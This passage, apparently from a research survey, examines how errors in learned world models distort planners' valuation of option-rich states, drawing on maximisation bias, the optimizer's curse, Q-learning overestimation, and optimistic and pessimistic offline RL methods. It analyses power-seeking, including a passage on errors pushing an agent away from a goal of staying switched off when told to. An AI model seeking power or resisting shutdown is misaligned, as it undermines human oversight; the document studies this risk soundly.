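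Maes and colleagues found that prediction error rose as the recordings became less familiar, which agrees with Hansen and Wang. But in both models examined, successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors, even in the least familiar recordings. Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs cause most planning failures and that the size of the prediction error matters less.

Another explanation is that average error mixes mistakes that affect the plan with mistakes that don't. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tests this by keeping a model's total error fixed and changing which parts of the state contain the error. Error in the parts that a decision depends on predicted planning success better than total error did. In the hall, a model that gets the colour of every wall wrong can still lead to the right door, while a model that only swaps two doors may not.

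In a state with many options, planning depends most on accurately predicting how the outcomes of different actions differ. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) measures the error in these predicted differences by comparing predictions for different actions from the same starting state. Training on more varied actions reduced this error on three tasks. It's unclear whether planning also improved, because all eight confidence intervals for the change in real performance included zero.

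Maes and colleagues also changed the appearance of Push-T and measured how often plans succeeded. A new background colour cut success from 50.8% to 6% for two models, and from 20% to 10% for another. The colour doesn't affect where the agent can push the block, so POWER stays the same. A state can therefore become badly modelled without gaining or losing any options.

A result from the same platform fits the MuZero findings. Maes and colleagues trained several systems on a fixed set of expert recordings. The planner TD-MPC2 succeeded in 12% of episodes, while the three other world models succeeded in 78% to 94%. The researchers conjecture that TD-MPC2 chose actions that were not in the recordings, and that its model made misleading predictions about them.

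### Rules that carry over to new states

Rarity matters less if a model has learned rules that apply in many places, such as how doors work. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets. The researchers fine-tuned language models to predict the next board from the current one and everyone's orders. The models predicted two-player games, which were not in their training data, clearly better than a simple rule that assumes every order succeeds.

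*UniAction* (2026) describes a video world model that accepts several kinds of action, including forces, camera movements, hand poses and robot poses. Each training example contained only one kind, but the model generated videos that combined different kinds. The evidence is three long example videos, which show that the model can combine actions but not how accurately it does so.

Hansen and Wang's results on new tasks are harder to interpret. Without further training, planning with their model scored 0.276 on ten unseen tasks, compared with 0.118 for random actions. Yet the predicted video for those tasks was far worse than repeating the last frame. The planner also began its search from a policy that imitates the training data, so its success may come more from that policy than from accurate predictions.

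### Untried combinations of tools

One argument that option-rich states are harder to predict is that options can be combined, leaving less data for each combination. An agent with ten tools can use them in 1,023 different sets (2¹⁰ − 1). If 1,000 records are spread over these sets at random, about 385 sets will not appear. With two tools, there are only three sets, and each will appear hundreds of times in the same number of records.

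How much this matters depends on how the tools interact. If each tool has the same effect whatever else the agent carries, a model that has learned the ten separate effects can predict every combination. If each pair of tools also has its own joint effect, the model has to learn 45 more. If every set behaves in its own way, the agent has to try every set.

*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of new combination. In the first, features combine in new ways while the objects and their relations stay the same, as when a familiar door has an unfamiliar colour. In the second, the combination of objects and relations is new, as when an agent first has a ladder, a rope and a locked window in the same room. Tools mostly create options by combining objects in new ways, and the paper notes that researchers have done relatively little testing on such combinations.

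Strictly speaking, this is an argument about data. If the model had as many records of each combination as it has of each single tool, the number of combinations would not make any of them harder to predict. But the number of combinations doubles with each new tool, so no realistic dataset could cover them all equally.

### Other agents react

Powerful positions could be hard to predict even with plenty of data, because of how other agents respond to them. If a corner shop cuts its prices, competitors may not notice, but if the country's largest supermarket does, they may start a price war. The more an actor can affect others, the more reason they have to respond, and they may respond in ways that have never been recorded.

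*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that data from before an AI system is deployed can't show how others will adapt to its influence, and that people may change their behaviour because they expect the system to predict them. It also argues that treating others as a fixed part of the environment makes the problem manageable only until they adapt. *MetaMind* (2026) argues that world models built for a single agent can't support strategic planning around other agents, because those agents have their own goals and change their behaviour.

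Ni and colleagues measured how much other agents' choices matter for prediction. They gave models either everyone's actions or only the agent's own, and asked them to predict the next board in Diplomacy or the direction of a price on Polymarket, a betting market. The table gives results for the larger of their two fine-tuned models.

| Correct predictions | Everyone's actions given | Only the agent's own given |
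|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, all phases | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Diplomacy, movement phases | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| Diplomacy, other phases | 100% | 40.0% |
| Polymarket, price direction | 65.5% | 60.2% |

The Diplomacy score is strict, because a single misplaced unit makes the whole board count as wrong. Still, in movement phases, when the models were given only the agent's orders, none did better than a rule that carries out those orders and assumes the other players do nothing. Longer histories, more data and larger models helped little.

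The Polymarket results partly point the other way. Knowing other traders' orders improved predictions substantially when the agent did nothing, but barely helped when the agent placed a large order that itself drove the price. Over the hour the models had to predict, a trader with enough money to move the market faced less uncertainty about others than a bystander did.

Power can therefore make the future easier or harder to predict, depending on whether the agent's action settles the outcome before others can respond. Ni and colleagues did not compare strong and weak players in otherwise similar positions, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

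### Control requires predictable outcomes

The main argument against the idea that options make prediction harder comes from the definition of empowerment. Salge and colleagues write it as a difference between two uncertainties, for whichever way of choosing actions makes that difference largest:

Empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the agent's sensors will read next, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the agent's action is known. Even a perfect world model can't remove H(S | A), so randomness in the environment both lowers empowerment and makes prediction harder.

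The hall with ten rooms shows the size of the effect. Suppose each door leads to its own room with some probability and otherwise to one of the other nine at random. The robot then stays in whichever room it enters.

| Chance that a door leads to its own room | Remaining uncertainty | Empowerment | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.91 |
| 80% | 1.4 bits | 2.0 bits | 0.82 |
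| 50% | 2.6 bits | 0.7 bits | 0.68 |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |

In the last row, every door leads to a random room. The hall then has zero empowerment and the same POWER as the corridor, despite its ten doors. A state with unreliable actions offers fewer real options than it appears to, so states that count as option-rich under either measure tend to have reliable actions.

But the argument doesn't show that option-rich states are easier to predict than option-poor ones. The corridor has zero empowerment and is perfectly predictable, because only one thing can happen there. Option-rich states can also be very random. If each of the ten doors opened onto its own floor of 100 rooms, and the robot ended up in one of them at random, the hall would still have 3.3 bits of empowerment, but after the robot chose a door, 6.6 bits of uncertainty would remain about which room it would reach.

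An environment can also be predictable in principle but hard to learn. Imagine a panel with 1,000 buttons, each of which reliably does something different. Its empowerment is about 10 bits, and someone with the manual could predict every outcome. But if the buttons follow no pattern, an agent that has pressed 100 of them knows almost nothing about the other 900, so its model will predict them poorly for lack of data, even though their effects aren't random.

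The same definition limits the argument about other agents. If rivals respond unpredictably to everything a dominant company does, the company has less empowerment than you would expect from its wealth, because its actions no longer determine what happens. The argument from reactions is strongest for actors with large resources, but these are often not the actors whose actions reliably work, for whom the argument from control is strongest.

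### What a competent agent must know

A theorem seems to rule out large errors in option-rich states, at least for capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can work out the environment's dynamics from them. If an action leads to a particular next state with probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

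√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door jams on 20% of tries. We ask the agent to try the door 100 times and get either at most k jams or more than k, using its first action to show which result it is aiming for. A competent agent aims for the likelier result. It will choose "more than k" when k is 5 and "at most k" when k is 40, switching at around 20. The switching point therefore reveals the agent's implicit estimate of how often the door jams.

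With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound for this door is 6 percentage points. It shrinks as the agent masters longer goals or fails less often. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound is 1.5 points, so a model that assigns the event zero probability would satisfy it. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent does not have to learn very unlikely transitions.

An unlikely transition is different from a state that is rare in the data. Each button press in the twenty-step lock has only one possible outcome, so P is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions must therefore know the lock exactly, however rarely the lock opens in its training data. On this reading, a capable agent can't be badly wrong about option-rich states just because they are rare.

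However, the theorem assumes competence and doesn't establish whether training will produce it. An agent that never learned to open the lock would fail at every goal beyond it, so the theorem would not apply. The result also doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the dynamics.

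The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Rooms that lock, irreversible choices and permanent shutdown break this assumption, and options matter most in these cases. When the assumption holds, differences in POWER shrink as the agent becomes more patient, as they did in the hub with two-way doors. The theorem is therefore least informative about environments where a patient agent has the most reason to seek power.

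Two more assumptions are that the agent sees the whole state and that the dynamics never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the first assumption, allows agents that choose actions at random, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. But it still assumes fixed dynamics, so neither version covers rivals who change their behaviour as an agent gains power.

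Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error of the recovered world model fell at about the rate the theorem suggests, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The reported errors are averages over all transitions, so we can't tell from them whether the mistakes were concentrated in states with many options.

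Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that is badly wrong about the likely effects of its actions in states with many options cannot reliably carry out long plans through those states. It may still attempt such plans if its errors make them look better than they are.

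## When do model errors make option-rich states look too attractive?

A plan can get the highest predicted score because it is good or because the model has overestimated it. The more plans a state offers, the more likely the model is to have badly overestimated at least one of them. An option-rich state can therefore look better than it is even if the model is as accurate there as anywhere else, and even if its estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Researchers call this maximisation bias.

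Proofs and experiments firmly establish that the bias exists. The evidence that it makes planners with learned world models favor option-rich states is weaker, and consists mostly of arithmetic and a theorem about game-playing programs.

### The best of ten noisy estimates

Suppose a state offers m equally good options. The model's estimate of each one is off by a random amount between −e and e, with every amount equally likely, and the errors are independent. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the highest estimate is then too high on average by

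e(m − 1)/(m + 1)

As in the calculation of POWER, the highest of m random numbers between 0 and 1 averages m/(m+1). Stretching the range to run from −e to e gives 2e × m/(m+1) − e, which simplifies to the formula. The bias is zero with one option and approaches e as m grows.

Suppose a planner chooses between a safe state and a hub with ten options. The safe state is worth 0.6, and the planner's estimate of it is exact. Each option at the hub is worth 0.5, but the model's estimates are off by up to 0.3 either way. The bias is 0.3 × 9/11, or 0.245, so the hub looks worth about 0.75 on average. The planner goes there and gets 0.5. If the hub had only two options, the bias would be 0.1 and the hub would look worth 0.6, the same as the safe state.

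| Options at the hub | How good the hub looks, on average | How often the planner picks the hub if it knows the safe state's value | How often it picks the hub if that value is equally uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 56% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 98% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.79 | nearly 100% | 82% |

In the last column, the model's estimate of the safe state is also off by up to 0.3. The planner still picks the ten-option hub about three times in four, so the hub can look too attractive even when the model's errors are no larger there than elsewhere.

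If errors are larger in option-rich states, they multiply the bias that comes from choosing among more options. In the jamming-door example, each of the hall's ten doors had a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, so the door that looks most reliable will look about 6 points better than it is. With two doors and the same 1,000 visits, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the bias only 1 point. There is no bias in the corridor, because the robot has only one door to choose.

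### Real choice raises a state's value in the same way

Having options is valuable because an agent can take the best one, and the best of ten is usually better than a typical one. Suppose the hub's ten options differ in value, with values spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, and the model predicts each value exactly. The best option is then worth 0.745 on average, the same figure as before, but now the planner actually obtains that value. Because the scores look alike in both cases, a planner that uses only the scores cannot distinguish real differences from errors.

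In practice, the scores would usually reflect both real differences and errors. Suppose the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the values around 0.5 and the errors around zero. The highest of ten estimates is then 0.72 on average, but that option is worth only 0.61 on average, because half of the variation among the estimates is error. A planner with a perfect model would find an option worth 0.65 on average. The errors therefore make the hub look better than it is and lead the planner to choose worse options on average.

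Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The post describes a decision tree in which chance determines which of many decisions you face, and each decision has two options. If you always pick the option that looks better and then add up the estimates, you overestimate the value of the whole tree. Averaging over many decisions doesn't remove the bias, because it is in the same direction for each decision. A planner that looks several steps ahead has this problem at every state where it compares options.

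*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that if each estimate is right on average, the option a planner picks will on average be worth no more than its estimate, whatever the pattern of errors. The picked option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero.

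Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate back toward the value expected beforehand, and pulling harder when the estimates are noisier. In the mixed example, the right correction moves every estimate halfway back to 0.5, so the best option looks worth 0.61, which is what the planner gets. This doesn't change which option looks best at the hub, but it can change whether the planner goes there. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. This is hard to answer for a state with little data, because the planner would need to know how wrong its model is where it has the least evidence.

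### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The bias is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), a correction to the original paper's simulations, considers three options whose estimated values have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The bias is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its maximum in navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal merit, and close to zero in games, where few moves are good. The bias is therefore largest when having a choice adds the least value, so a hall of ten equally good rooms will look better than a corridor with one of them, even though it is no better.

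Errors that all the options share have no such effect. In Smith and Winkler's example, an analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each of two equally good options by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always identical, this falls to 50%, and the average error is zero. For normal errors, a correlation of ρ between every pair multiplies the bias by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, found the same tendency in simulations of two options with correlated errors.

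van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, seem at first to contradict this, because they prove that an upward bias does not require independent errors. However, their theorem assumes that the errors within a state add up to zero, which rules out an error that raises or lowers every option together.

Whether errors make the hall look too attractive therefore depends heavily on how the world model generalises. If the model pools its records of all the doors, it has one estimate for the whole hall, which is as likely to be too low as too high. If it learns each door separately, its errors differ from door to door, and the planner picks the door with the highest estimate, which tends to be an overestimate.

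Averaging several models shrinks the bias if their errors are independent. With four models, the ten-option hub would look worth about 0.63 instead of 0.75, and the planner would still choose it about three times in four. With sixteen, the hub would look worth 0.57, and the planner would choose it about one time in ten. But models trained on the same records have the same gaps in their data, so averaging can remove errors caused by random differences in training but not errors about options that nobody tried.

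The bias also depends on the shape of the errors. The table gives the bias for equally good options under three error distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, an estimate is exactly right 99% of the time and too high or too low by 10 the rest of the time. The figures for normal errors with 2 and 10 options are from Smith and Winkler, and the others come from the same kind of calculation.

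| Options | Evenly spread errors | Normal errors | Rare but large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 3.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 9.93 |

A world model may make rare but large errors, such as predicting a way through a solid wall. These do little harm when there are few options, because probably no estimate contains one. With 1,000 options, however, at least one estimate is almost certain to be far too high. Waltz and Okhrin cite a general bound on the bias that comes from taking the highest estimate. It implies that if all m estimates are equally noisy, the bias is at most √(m − 1) standard deviations, or three for ten options.

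The lower rows of the table matter because planners compare sequences of actions, and ten doors at each of three steps make 1,000 plans. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) describe the resulting trade-off in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When a planner considers more policies, the best of them gets closer to the true optimum, but more policies could also have a different value in the model than in the real environment. They call the resulting failure planner overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data.

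### Noise acts like a random goal

None of this shows that errors make a planner seek options for a larger share of goals. With a perfect model, the very patient robot goes right for 10/11 of random goals. If we add independent errors of the same size to its estimate of every room, each of the eleven rooms is still equally likely to have the highest estimate, so the share stays at 10/11.

The errors change which goals send the robot to the right. Suppose they are so large that they swamp the real differences between rooms. The robot then goes right 10/11 of the time whatever its goal is, even when the corridor's room is the best one. It also goes left 1/11 of the time when the best room is off the hall. Over all goals, these two kinds of mistake are equally common, but a goal that favours the corridor is much more likely to lead to a mistake than one that favours the hall.

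Large errors therefore have the same effect as replacing the agent's goal with a random one, and most random goals are easier to achieve with more options open. If the agent's real goal was also random, this makes no difference on average. But if its designers chose a goal best served by a state with few options, such as staying switched off when told to, the errors push the agent toward states whose extra options don't help it achieve that goal.

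The overall share also rises if the model is less accurate in the hall than in the corridor. With errors of up to 0.3 in the estimates for the hall's ten rooms and none for the corridor's room, the robot goes right for 94% of goals instead of 91%. Adding rooms that don't exist can have the opposite effect, because an extra room matters more where there was only one to begin with. If the model adds one such room to each side, the hall appears to have eleven rooms and the corridor two, so the robot goes right for only 11/13 of goals, or 85%.

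The closest evidence that pure error can draw a planner to states with many options comes from chess programs. A program that searches ahead scores the positions it reaches, and Beal and Smith (1994) replaced those scores with random numbers. When the program looked only one move ahead, it played at random, but its play improved rapidly as it looked further ahead.

Levene and Fenner explain why in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. The program's search takes the highest score among the available positions on its own turn and the lowest on its opponent's. If scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, a move that leaves the opponent two replies gets an average score of 1/3, and a move that leaves ten gets 1/11. More choice on the program's own turn raises the score. Levene and Fenner prove that the program is at least as likely to pick one move as another if the first gives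 the program at least as much choice at every later turn and gives the opponent no more. If the amount of choice differs at all, the program is more likely to pick the first move.

In chess, an attraction to options happens to be useful even when it comes entirely from error, because players with more available moves tend to win. The theorem is limited because it assumes that all positions at the same depth after a given move offer the same number of choices, and because in many real positions neither move is better on every later turn. The program also uses the exact rules of chess, so its errors are in its scores and not in its predictions of what happens next.

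### Learners that prefer a losing state

Agents without a world model show the same bias. Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took toward the reward it received plus the highest estimate in the next state. Because it uses the highest estimate, it passes overestimates back to earlier states.

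Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning contains an example that *ADDQ* (2025) also discusses. From the starting state, going right ends the episode with no reward. Going left leads to a second state with many actions, each of which gives a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so going left is worse on average. Yet across 10,000 simulated runs, Q-learning went left much more often than right early in training. Even in the long run, it went left more often than it should have.

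The number of actions strongly affects how long the second state's estimated value stays above zero. Suppose the learner has tried each action there equally often and uses the average payment as its estimate. With ten actions, the highest estimate is expected to stay above zero until the learner has tried each action about 237 times. With two actions, this takes 32 tries each. With only one action, the estimate would be −0.1 on average from the start.

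Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, remark that the bias becomes severe when there are many actions. They add that it can be a particular problem when some states offer more actions than others and the learner uses its current estimates to guide exploration, because the learner then tends to choose actions with larger biases, which makes its exploration worse. This is almost exactly the claim about option-rich states, but they infer it from their analysis and did not test it.

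Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the bias can be large in practice when they tested DQN, a program that combines Q-learning with a deep neural network, on Atari games. In six games they examined closely, DQN's estimates of future reward were consistently higher than what it went on to earn. In two of these, the overestimates were extreme, and the program's scores fell when the overestimates began. Using one network to pick the action and another to estimate its value made the estimates much more accurate and raised scores on several games. The experiments did not compare states with many and few options, so they do not show that the bias draws agents toward states with many options.

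In a smaller demonstration, the same researchers linked the bias to sparse data. They fitted a separate curve to the value of each of ten actions, using exact values at a limited number of states. All ten actions were equally good, but the highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. Errors were larger where the sampled states were further apart. A more flexible curve that passed through every sample had larger errors between samples, which led to larger overestimates. The data contained no randomness, so gaps in coverage were enough to produce the bias.

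The two-network method can also overcorrect. When the options' true values differ, the network that picks an option will sometimes pick an inferior one, so the average estimate falls below the value of the best option. *ADDQ* notes that this underestimation can occur in the textbook example too.

### Treating the unknown as good

Some methods make unfamiliar options look attractive on purpose. In *R-MAX*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) describe an agent whose world model initially assigns the highest possible reward to every action in every state. The agent follows the best plan according to this model and corrects the model as it observes what happens. Lecture slides by Guestrin (2013) explain that, in the model, an action whose effects the agent doesn't know leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever.

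This rule favours states with many actions until the agent has tried them all. After 20 random visits to a hall with ten doors, the robot has a 79% chance of having left at least one door untried, compared with about two in a million for a hall with two doors. If a door is untried, R-MAX would treat the hall as a way to get the maximum reward. A model that leaves out untried doors would make the same hall look worse than it is, so the effect of missing data depends on what the model assumes about untried actions.

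Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that R-MAX comes close to the best possible average reward within a reasonable amount of time, because the agent is optimistic about actions it hasn't tried and so tries them. Maximisation bias, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out, appears after the agent has updated its estimates, when they seem certain. It can lead a planner to choose an action because a few lucky records made it look good. An agent that plans from a fixed dataset can't correct either mistake by trying the action.

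### A planner that works only with a perfect model

A simulated robotics experiment shows how badly a planner can fail when its model is wrong. In *Modeling What Changes*, Thakkar, Shah and Gote (2026) used a planner to push one of three boxes on a table to within 5 centimetres of a target. At every step, the planner sampled 256 15-step action sequences and refined its search three times. The researchers changed only the model the planner used to predict the results.

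| What chose the actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Planner with the true simulator | 100% |
| Hand-written controller | 95% |
| Random actions | 15% |
| Planner with either learned model, original training | 0% |
| Planner with the model that predicts which boxes move, retrained | 23% |
| Planner with the model that predicts every box's position, retrained | 0% |

With the true simulator, the planner reached the target in about 11 steps, but with the learned models it did worse than random actions. Thakkar and colleagues attribute this to the planner querying the models on states that were rare or absent in their training data. They then retrained both models on more varied data, including more of the angles from which the planner might approach a box, and changed the inputs of the model that predicts which boxes move. That model improved to 23%, but this was not significantly better than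 random.

The experiment doesn't show that the planner was attracted to options. Every condition had three boxes, and the researchers didn't measure whether the planner headed for positions from which it could do more. The two models also made opposite errors. The model that predicts every position predicted that untouched boxes would move by 5 to 10 centimetres, so the planner found ways to reach its goal that didn't exist. The other model, which predicts which boxes will move, often predicted that none would, so pushes that would have worked looked useless.

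## When do model errors hide the value of options?

Model errors can also make a state with many options look worse than it is. This happens when the model leaves options out, when its predictions of where each action leads are uncertain, or when its predictions do not depend on the agent's actions. Some planners add to the effect by deliberately lowering the score of any plan with uncertain predictions. Simple arithmetic shows that all of these can hide options. Experiments have tested these planners but have not compared states with many options to states with few.

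### Options that the model leaves out

A planner cannot choose an option that its model does not contain. In the earlier example, the hub has ten options worth 0.5 each and the safe state is worth 0.6. Suppose one of the ten is really worth 0.8. A planner with an accurate model always goes to the hub and takes that option. If the model leaves it out, the hub looks worth 0.5 and the planner never goes there, even if the model is right about the other nine.

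The risk depends on how the data collector chose among the options. If the choices were random, as with the hall's doors, 20 visits leave a 12% chance that nobody has tried the good option. If an operator favored one particular other option, taking it on 90% of visits and choosing evenly among the rest otherwise, the chance is 80%.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, found the same effect when they looked for a quick way to estimate empowerment. They tried a random sample of action sequences and counted the different states these reached. Sampling can only undercount the states, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. Suppose ten states are within reach, so the true empowerment is 3.3 bits. If a random sequence is equally likely to reach each one, their formula implies that 50 sampled sequences reach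 9.9 of the states on average. If 91% of sequences lead to one state and 1% to each of the others, 50 sampled sequences reach only 4.6 on average, and the estimate is about 2.2 bits.

The samples came from an exact model, so a planner can miss options even when its model contains them. MuZero's policy prior could have the same effect because it keeps the search near familiar actions.

### Blurred options

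Suppose four actions lead to four rooms, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters. If each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, POWER is 4/5 and empowerment is 2 bits. Now suppose the model's predictions are uncertain, so that each action has a probability of 0.7 of leading to its intended room and 0.1 of leading to each of the others. From best to worst, the rooms are worth 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on average, so POWER under the model is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.68. Empowerment falls to 0.64 bits, because 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the room remain once the action is known.

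| Probability of the intended room | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.64 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

The model in the last row ignores the agent's actions, a fault that Hansen and Wang describe. A planner with such a model values a state at the average of its options instead of the best one. It would value the hub with one good option at 0.53 and so choose the safe state.

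Empowerment is much more sensitive to blurring than POWER. At a probability of 0.7, the four actions still have slightly more POWER than two reliable ones (0.68 against 0.67), but less empowerment (0.64 bits against 1). An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore choose two reliable actions over the four blurred ones.

Blurring of this kind doesn't change which action looks best. If the rooms are worth exactly 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, an agent already in the state still picks the action intended for the best room and gets 0.8. But blurring makes the state look less valuable when the planner compares it with others before entering it. The planner would choose a safe state worth 0.7 over these four rooms, which look worth 0.68.

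A model can leave out an option and still do well on ordinary accuracy tests. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a state where 99 of 100 actions lead to the same place and one leads somewhere else. The agent can reach two different places, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If a model predicted that all 100 actions led to the same place, the empowerment calculated from it would be zero, but the model would be wrong about only 1% of randomly chosen actions.

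### When ignorance looks like noise

Salge and colleagues' 2013 introduction to empowerment points out that the more uncertainty there is in an agent's model of a state, the lower the empowerment the agent computes for that state. The 2014 paper gives the example of an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. If the agent knows where it is, it can predict the four different results of its moves, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict where any move will take it, so its estimate is zero.

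An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore avoid states that look noisy. Salge and colleagues warn that such a state may only be poorly explored, and that exploring it would then be better in the long run. In 2013 they left open how an agent could tell noisy states from poorly explored ones, and in 2014 they wrote that the theory of empowerment with incomplete models had barely begun.

The difference matters because an agent's ignorance can lower its estimated empowerment even when it knows how many options it has. Suppose the agent has four candidate maps of the four rooms. In each map the four actions lead to four different rooms, but no two maps agree about any action. One map has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Averaging the maps gives the blurred model above, with 0.64 bits of empowerment, but each map alone gives 2 bits. The agent is certain that it has four options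 and is unsure only which action leads to which room. If it could leave the rooms again, it could find the correct map by trying one action once, but no number of tries would help if the doors were truly random.

### The same ignorance can raise or lower a state's value

When the model is unsure about options, maximisation bias makes them look better and blurring makes them look worse, because the planner handles its uncertainty differently in each case. In the earlier mixed example, half of the variation among the estimates of ten options was error. After Smith and Winkler's correction, which pulls the estimates toward 0.5, the remaining uncertainty about each option has a standard deviation of 0.07.

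| How the planner handles its uncertainty | How good the best-looking option seems, on average |
|---|---|
| Takes the estimates at face value | 0.72 |
| Corrects them, then adds one standard deviation | 0.68 |
| Corrects them | 0.61 |
| Corrects them, then subtracts one standard deviation | 0.54 |

In all four cases the planner would pick the same option, which is worth 0.61 on average. Only the comparison with other states changes. If the alternative were a safe state worth 0.58, a planner that used these averages would choose the state with ten options under the first three rules and the safe state under the fourth.

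Jung and colleagues built an agent that learns its model as it goes and moves toward states with high empowerment. When the model's prediction for an action is uncertain, the agent optimistically raises the empowerment score of the predicted state. At the greatest uncertainty, the score is as high as if every possible sequence of actions led to a different state. In their test, the agent could apply five different forces to a pendulum and looked three steps ahead, which gave 125 possible sequences and a maximum score of about 7 bits.

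The agent first swung the pendulum into the upright region, where empowerment is high, after about 250 steps. As its predictions improved, the bonus shrank and the agent relied on its ordinary estimates. Jung and colleagues compared the agent with R-MAX but not with the same agent without the bonus, so we can't tell how much the bonus helped.

### Planners that penalise uncertainty

For agents that learn from a fixed dataset and so can't test their optimism, two methods from 2020 use pessimism instead. The first, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracts a penalty from the reward for every predicted step:

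penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The gap between what a plan earns in the model and what it earns in reality is a discounted sum over the plan's steps. Each step contributes the difference in value between the next state the model predicts and the one that really follows. If the penalty is at least as large as that difference at every step, the plan's penalised score can't be higher than what it really earns.

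This guarantee holds only if u never understates the error, and nobody has such a u in practice. Yu and colleagues train several models, each of which predicts a range of next states, and use the widest range as u. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

The second method, *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020), divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. It trains four models and marks a pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. In the model used for planning, an unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. The model's accuracy on an unknown pair is uncertain, so the method may also rule out options that the model predicts correctly.

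MOPO and MOReL treat a brief passage through unfamiliar states differently. Suppose that at γ = 0.9 an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.6 per step, a discounted total of 6. It can also spend one step in an unfamiliar doorway for no reward and then stay in a familiar room for 0.8 per step, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. A MOPO planner goes through the doorway if the penalty there is below 1.2, but a MOReL planner never does, because in its model the doorway leads to HALT.

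If the room is unfamiliar too, MOPO's penalty applies at every step. A penalty of 0.3 per step reduces the 7.2 to 4.2, and the agent stays where it is. MOPO can therefore hide the value of an unfamiliar region with many options even if it lets the agent through an unfamiliar door.

Later work builds on these two designs. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes methods that cut plans off at unknown actions, like MOReL, from methods that subtract a penalty, like MOPO. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a framework that can combine both. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a predicted plan when it enters a region where the model is unreliable. This is like MOReL's absorbing state, but with a reward of zero instead of a large negative one. Zero is a penalty only if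 the agent would otherwise expect positive rewards. In a task where every step has a negative reward, ending the plan early would avoid further negative rewards, so the same rule could make unfamiliar states attractive.

### What pessimism costs

In the hub example, the planner again has the exact value of the safe state, and its estimates of the hub's options are off by up to 0.3 either way. Subtracting 0.3 from each estimate prevents overestimates, but it also lowers the range of the good option's estimate from 0.5–1.1 to 0.2–0.8. The lowered estimate exceeds the safe state's value of 0.6 only one time in three.

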